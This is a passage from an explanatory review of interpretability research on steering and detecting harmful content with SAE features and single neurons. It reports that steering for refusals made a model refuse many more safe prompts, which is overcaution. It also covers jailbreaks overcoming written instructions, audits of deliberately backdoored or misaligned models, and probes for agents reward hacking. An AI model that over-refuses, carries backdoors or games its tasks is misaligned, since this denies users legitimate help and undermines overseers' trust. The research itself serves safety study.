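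Much of that gain can be explained by answer format, though. Gemma sometimes replied with something other than A, B, C or D, and many of the chosen features concern format. In one run, CorrSteer reached 56.3%, but forcing the unsteered model to choose one of the four letters achieved about three quarters of the same improvement, reaching 55.4%. On grade-school mathematics, CorrSteer's main version lowered accuracy from 54.4% to 40.3%, though results varied widely between runs, and its side-effect ratio was worse than fine-tuning's (0.74 versus 0.65).

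The researchers did not fine-tune a model to refuse, so the claim of fewer side effects does not extend to safety. Steering for refusals raised the average share of harmful requests refused on the HarmBench test from 46.6% to 73.8%. Steering had only 108 training examples, and the results varied a lot. A separate run shows the drawback of steering at different strengths, given as multiples of the usual one.

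| Strength | Harmful requests refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

At the usual strength, over-refusal was nine times as high as before and rose by more points than refusals of harmful requests did, although Cho and colleagues write that it stays low. Exam accuracy hardly changed, so a test of general ability would not have revealed the problem.

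Correlation may also be too narrow a criterion. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compared several statistical rankings of this kind and found that the top-ranked features alone were not the best set for steering. Features with directions similar to a probe's tended to steer about equally well, so when a concept is split across several features, a ranking can leave out useful ones.

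### Detection and control of toxicity in images with text

*Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures detection and control separately for implicit toxicity, where an image and a text are harmless alone but harmful together. It compares LlavaGuard, a model built to judge whether images are safe, with the general-purpose Qwen3.5-9B. For each model, the researchers trained an SAE with 16,384 features at layer 24, and a classifier that uses those features to label inputs as benign, explicitly toxic or implicitly toxic.

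They then set the highest-ranked features to zero. A useful edit would remove the signal for implicit toxicity without making benign inputs look toxic. The table gives the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class.

| Features set to zero | LlavaGuard, implicit toxicity | LlavaGuard, benign | Qwen3.5, implicit toxicity | Qwen3.5, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 chosen at random | 87.3% | 78.0% | 88.7% | 82.6% |
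| Top 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% | 82.6% |
| Top 4 | 0.0% | 99.4% | 91.9% | 80.2% |
| Top 8 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 12.3% |
| Top 16 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.8% | 0.1% |

The classifier can detect the signal equally well in both models, but setting features to zero removes it cleanly only in LlavaGuard, and only when the number of features is within a narrow range. Setting either one feature or 16 to zero in LlavaGuard made every benign input look explicitly toxic. In Qwen3.5, no number of features removed the signal cleanly.

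A feature's rank also poorly predicted how well it worked for steering. LlavaGuard's sixth-ranked feature removed the signal on its own without disturbing benign inputs, but its first-ranked feature could not. A plain difference of averages worked as well as the sixth-ranked feature, so the dictionary offered no advantage over dense steering here.

A probe can also detect harmful inputs accurately while relying on the wrong evidence. One trained on Qwen3.5's raw activations classified 88% of new examples correctly, but the probability it gave to implicit toxicity rose slightly, from 0.81 to 0.82, when the researchers removed the image. It had mostly learned to recognize suspicious texts. An edit based on such a probe could not target the combination of image and text that makes the input harmful.

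Even LlavaGuard's clean edit had little effect on the model's written answers. When Park and colleagues removed the selected directions while LlavaGuard was answering 200 harmful combinations, the share of unsafe answers fell from 95.5% to 92.0% with GPT-5.2 as the judge, and from 91.0% to 83.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Large effects are easy to obtain in the table because it reports results from a classifier that reads the edited features directly. In generated text, later layers may compensate for a change at one layer, and an answer has to change considerably before a judge reclassifies it.

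### When the user works against the steering

AxBench's ranking cannot simply be applied to refusals, because a model that declines to explain how to build a bomb gets 0 for following the instruction and therefore 0 overall. The benchmark also tests whether a method can add a concept, while detoxification has to keep one out. And AxBench's concepts are often narrow, as *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects, so a single feature can capture them more easily than it can capture toxicity.

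The larger difference is the user. Nobody in AxBench minds if an answer mentions apple trees, but someone who wants abuse or bomb instructions will try to undo whatever prevents them. A written instruction is vulnerable to this because the user can write another one that contradicts it. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, several of whom also worked on AxBench, tested this with concepts from the benchmark. Their method, RePS, trains on pairs of answers to the same request, one with the concept and one without. With a learned direction w added, training makes the first answer more likely relative to the second. To suppress the concept, the method removes w instead,

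h′ = h − [ReLU(h·w)/‖w‖²] w,

and training then favours the answer without the concept. Activations with no positive reading along w stay as they are.

RePS narrowed prompting's lead at adding concepts. It also continued to suppress concepts under jailbreak prompts that overcame a written instruction. This is the best evidence that AxBench's ranking of methods can change when users try to get around the suppression, but it supports trained interventions rather than SAE features, which RePS does not use. RePS's rule can also affect harmless texts when directions overlap, as with the medical text in the two-direction example.

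On safety tasks, prompting has sometimes beaten steering. A written instruction protected Llama 3.1 8B against fixed attacks better than CC-Delta did, and an instruction protected Phi-3 against attacks over several turns slightly better than steering its refusal feature did.

AxBench allows the steering strength to be tuned for each concept, using requests much like those in the test. A deployed model needs a setting that works for unseen requests, including hostile ones. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) makes this criticism of steering benchmarks in general. It tests methods with one fixed configuration and measures control, preserved abilities and reliability under stress.

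## Detecting and steering with single neurons

Most of the methods so far add a trained component to the language model, such as a dictionary, a probe, an adapter or a layer of named units. In autumn 2026 several researchers argued that a model's own neurons already separate concepts well enough to be useful. If they are right, an engineer could build a filter for threats or a correction for insults by looking up suitable neurons, without training anything.

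### What one neuron does

As in GPT-2, each neuron in an MLP layer adds its activation a_i times one fixed output vector u_i to the residual stream. Newer models such as Llama and Qwen compute the activation from two input vectors, g and k, instead of one:

a_i = SiLU(g_i·x) × (k_i·x),

where SiLU(z) = z × sigmoid(z). The first factor acts as a gate. If g·x is 3 and k·x is 2, the gate is 2.86 and the activation is 5.7. If k·x is −2 instead, the activation is −5.7, and the neuron adds the reverse of its output vector. If g·x is −3, the gate is nearly shut and the activation stays within 0.3 of zero in both cases. Every neuron therefore has two poles, one for each sign, and they can have different jobs.

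An engineer can use a_i as a detection score and u_i as a steering vector. A sparse autoencoder's encoder and decoder provide the same two things, but neurons need no further training, and setting one to zero removes exactly a_i u_i, with no reconstruction error. Models also have many neurons. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 14,336 in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in total.

Researchers had turned away from neurons partly because of how they measured them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units that lets Llama 3.1 8B choose correctly between singular and plural verbs. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output m, which required about 100 times as many units as the activations a_i. This is probably because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, while nothing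 singles out the coordinates of m. With a better estimate of each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and SAE features no longer had an advantage. Verb agreement is much simpler than harmful intent, though.

### What makes a neuron fire and what it adds

Descriptions of neurons usually summarize the texts that activate them, which makes many neurons look like mixtures of unrelated concepts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead examines what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", though an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John. The neuron adds "John" when its activation is negative,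 so steering with its output vector unchanged would push the model away from "John".

To read an output vector, the researchers used the Jacobian lens. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes it as a matrix J_ℓ, the average effect that a nudge at layer ℓ has on the final layer. If W_U is the matrix that turns the final activation into word scores, then

word scores = W_U J_ℓ u_i,

and the highest scores belong to the words that the neuron promotes.

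Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with the older finding that many neurons fire on unrelated inputs, because a neuron can fire in many different contexts and add the same concept in all of them.

The low figure is encouraging for steering, which uses only the output vector, but it is much less helpful for detection. Suppose a neuron promotes the word "kill" and fires both on threats and on questions about stopping a Python process. Its output vector is unambiguous for steering, but a threat filter based on its activation will also flag the programming questions. The result also depends on counting "John" as one concept, even though the name can refer to a password cracker or an evangelist. And because the lens describes vectors by the words they promote, it suits slurs better than harmful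 intent, which has no distinct vocabulary.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. An engineer can therefore compare or combine neurons from different layers, whereas SAEs usually have a separate dictionary for each layer.

### Detectors and steering vectors without labels

On the same day, November 23, 2026, the two researchers published tests on safety tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. In open-weight models, either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that activate each neuron most, an automated description, and the readout from the Jacobian lens. Neither method required anyone to label examples, although the agent method uses a language model's judgment in place of labels.

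The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the models about as well as trained methods. This would be expected if what a neuron adds mixes fewer concepts than what activates it. The selection method probably also helped steering, because Shone and Dunlap checked both what activates a neuron and what it adds, whereas choosing SAE features by detection alone had not improved steering in AxBench.

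Keyword search is a reasonable alternative for an engineer who has no labels, for instance in the first days after a new kind of misuse appears. Once labels exist, there seems to be little reason to keep using a single neuron, because a linear probe on the neurons' activations includes the single-neuron detector as the special case in which only one weight is nonzero. With enough varied examples, training will usually find a better solution than that one.

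The *Neuron Persona Library* shows how varied the effects of single neurons are. Qwen3-8B was asked "Who are you?" while being steered with each of its 442,368 neurons in turn, in both directions. The steering vector started at 1.25 times the length of a typical activation at that layer and was shortened, to as little as half that typical length, if the answer was incoherent. In 34,220 of the 884,736 answers (3.9%), the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus when steered with one neuron in layer 7.

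These are strong pushes, and the answers are somewhat unstable. About a third of the replies under strong pushes changed when the computer grouped the requests differently, though 536 of 580 clear personas reappeared in a rerun. A language model assigned all the labels, and a neuron may act differently on other questions. Still, one output vector is enough to redirect an answer. Most output vectors don't do this on this question, so it is hard to find the right neuron among hundreds of thousands.

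Neurons are also useful for finding out what fine-tuning has done to a model, because each neuron in the fine-tuned model corresponds to one in the original and an auditor can compare the two. Shone and Dunlap did this with models that researchers had deliberately given hidden flaws. Some had backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. Others had become broadly misaligned after narrow training or had picked up a trait from another model through seemingly unrelated data. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

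They also examined models that others had trained to unlearn dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, much as DPO leaves toxic vectors in place.

### Goodfire's argument that networks are already clean

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, makes the broadest case for neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that the field misread its main evidence for superposition. He thinks that a neuron starts with one concept and extends to neighbouring ones, rather than combining unrelated concepts, and calls this recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might take it for an arbitrary mixture.

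The best evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which almost no neurons in the last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data, and found 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret. Across versions that differed 300-fold in size, neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated things.

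The evidence is less firm for language models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The new percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job, and Cammarata warns against taking them as precise.

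*Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives some support to the older explanation that lack of room may cause neurons to mix concepts, at least in language models. It introduces a language model whose MLPs allow only a few neurons to be active at a time, which makes the neurons highly monosemantic, and traces how compression produces polysemanticity in such a model. As a compromise, it suggests training models with sparse neurons from the start and widening them moderately to make up for the lost performance.

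In November, Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly outweighed the others. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

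Two of these figures are less reassuring for a safety filter than they look. The 95% comes from comparisons with random text, and a passage about insults is far easier to distinguish from random text than from a quarrel in a novel. The 2.9% is an average, so the loss could rise much more on a few tokens. If the normal loss is 2.0 per token, the average rise is 0.058, which could come from a rise of 5.8 on one token in 100 and none on the rest. Those rare tokens might include the ones that determine whether the model refuses.

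In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum user testingthewaters (2026) raises the related objection that an explanation that works on familiar text may fail in unexpected situations, where problems are most likely. The user therefore asks for tests on jailbreaks, malicious prompts, gibberish and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. The CC-Delta experiments, in which jailbreaks weakened the selected features, are a reason to take this objection seriously.

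### More neurons per token in larger models

Goodfire's figures on sparsity came from one model. On November 28, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and counted how many neurons each model has to keep on each token. Dense models, which have no experts, gave these results:

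| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons that a model needs falls with size in all four families, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rises steeply.

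The study also recounted the active neurons kept in Goodfire's own model. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert, which is active on every token, out of their pruning. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule instead of 7.8%. If all the neurons are ranked together, 12% are enough.

The router may also explain some of the experts' apparent cleanness. If it sends an expert only text about chemistry, the expert's neurons will look selective whatever they compute. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting tokens with an ordinary clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did. The researchers had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token comes in.

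None of this refutes Cammarata's 90%, which concerns how many functions a neuron has. A large model might use 286,000 neurons on a token and still have one clear function for each. Cammarata would even expect larger networks to have more neurons, each with a narrower function. The reply is stronger against the idea that neurons with one clear function make a model easy to read. Even at Goodfire's 7.8%, a model uses 320 neurons per layer on every token. The Qwen Team's SAEs describe an activation with 50 or 100 features, which gives an engineer a shorter list to read but leaves out some of the activation.

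### Concepts that need many neurons

Even when only a few neurons carry a function, the individual neuron may be the wrong unit to study. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions. A group passed if removing it changed the prediction, and if keeping it while removing nearly all other MLP neurons in the layers concerned left the prediction mostly intact.

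In one group, six neurons in six layers make the model continue the word "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. Removing all six changed the predicted probabilities by a median KL divergence of 4.99, where 0 means no change. Keeping these six, plus four neurons that are active almost everywhere, and removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers gave a divergence of 0.053. Removing any one of the six had almost no effect because the others compensated. An engineer who removes a single insult neuron may also see almost no effect and wrongly conclude that the neuron has nothing to do with insults.

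Groups of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. The remaining prompts may involve computations that no small group of neurons performs, or the search may have missed the groups. Goodfire researchers, including one who co-wrote the November paper, did this study, so the company's evidence is more mixed than the essay's title suggests.

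Safety behaviour seems to involve many more neurons than predicting the word "an" does. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports that overwriting the activations of about 5% of neurons restored over 90% of a model's safety performance. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, 5% would be about 23,000 neurons. Many of these neurons also matter for helpfulness but need different activations for it, so knowing which neurons are involved is not enough to separate safety from helpfulness.

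Some of the relevant units may lie outside the MLPs. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* defines neurons more broadly and finds that those consistently crucial for handling harmful requests are mainly in the attention layers and differ between languages. A search limited to MLP neurons and English text would miss those in the attention layers and those specific to other languages. A filter built from its results could have the same gap in Hindi as the features in *Safe-SAIL*.

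### What this means for building a filter

If Goodfire is right, interpretable filters still need disentangled concepts, but most of the disentangling already happens during the model's training. A developer could keep a catalogue of neurons for each model and assemble a detector for a new danger within hours. A reviewer could trace every alarm to neurons with readable descriptions. The developer would also not need an SAE, which is expensive and may lack the relevant concept, as happened when DeepMind's team looked for harmful intent.

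If the critics are right, a catalogue will work for narrow concepts with distinctive words, such as slurs or the names of pathogens, and fail for broad ones. A filter for harmful intent would have to weigh thousands of neurons, many of which also fire on harmless requests. Choosing the weights by hand would be impractical, so the developer would train them on labelled examples, which would give them a probe. An SAE might still be worth training to find out what the probe has learned.

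Shone and Dunlap's results favour using neurons for steering, audits and detection before labels exist, and trained classifiers for detection once they do. Goodfire has also relied on training for detection. In September 2026, a few weeks before Cammarata's essay, it published *Models know when they're reward hacking*, which describes probes that monitor agents for cheating on their tasks. Three of the November neuron paper's five authors also worked on these probes.
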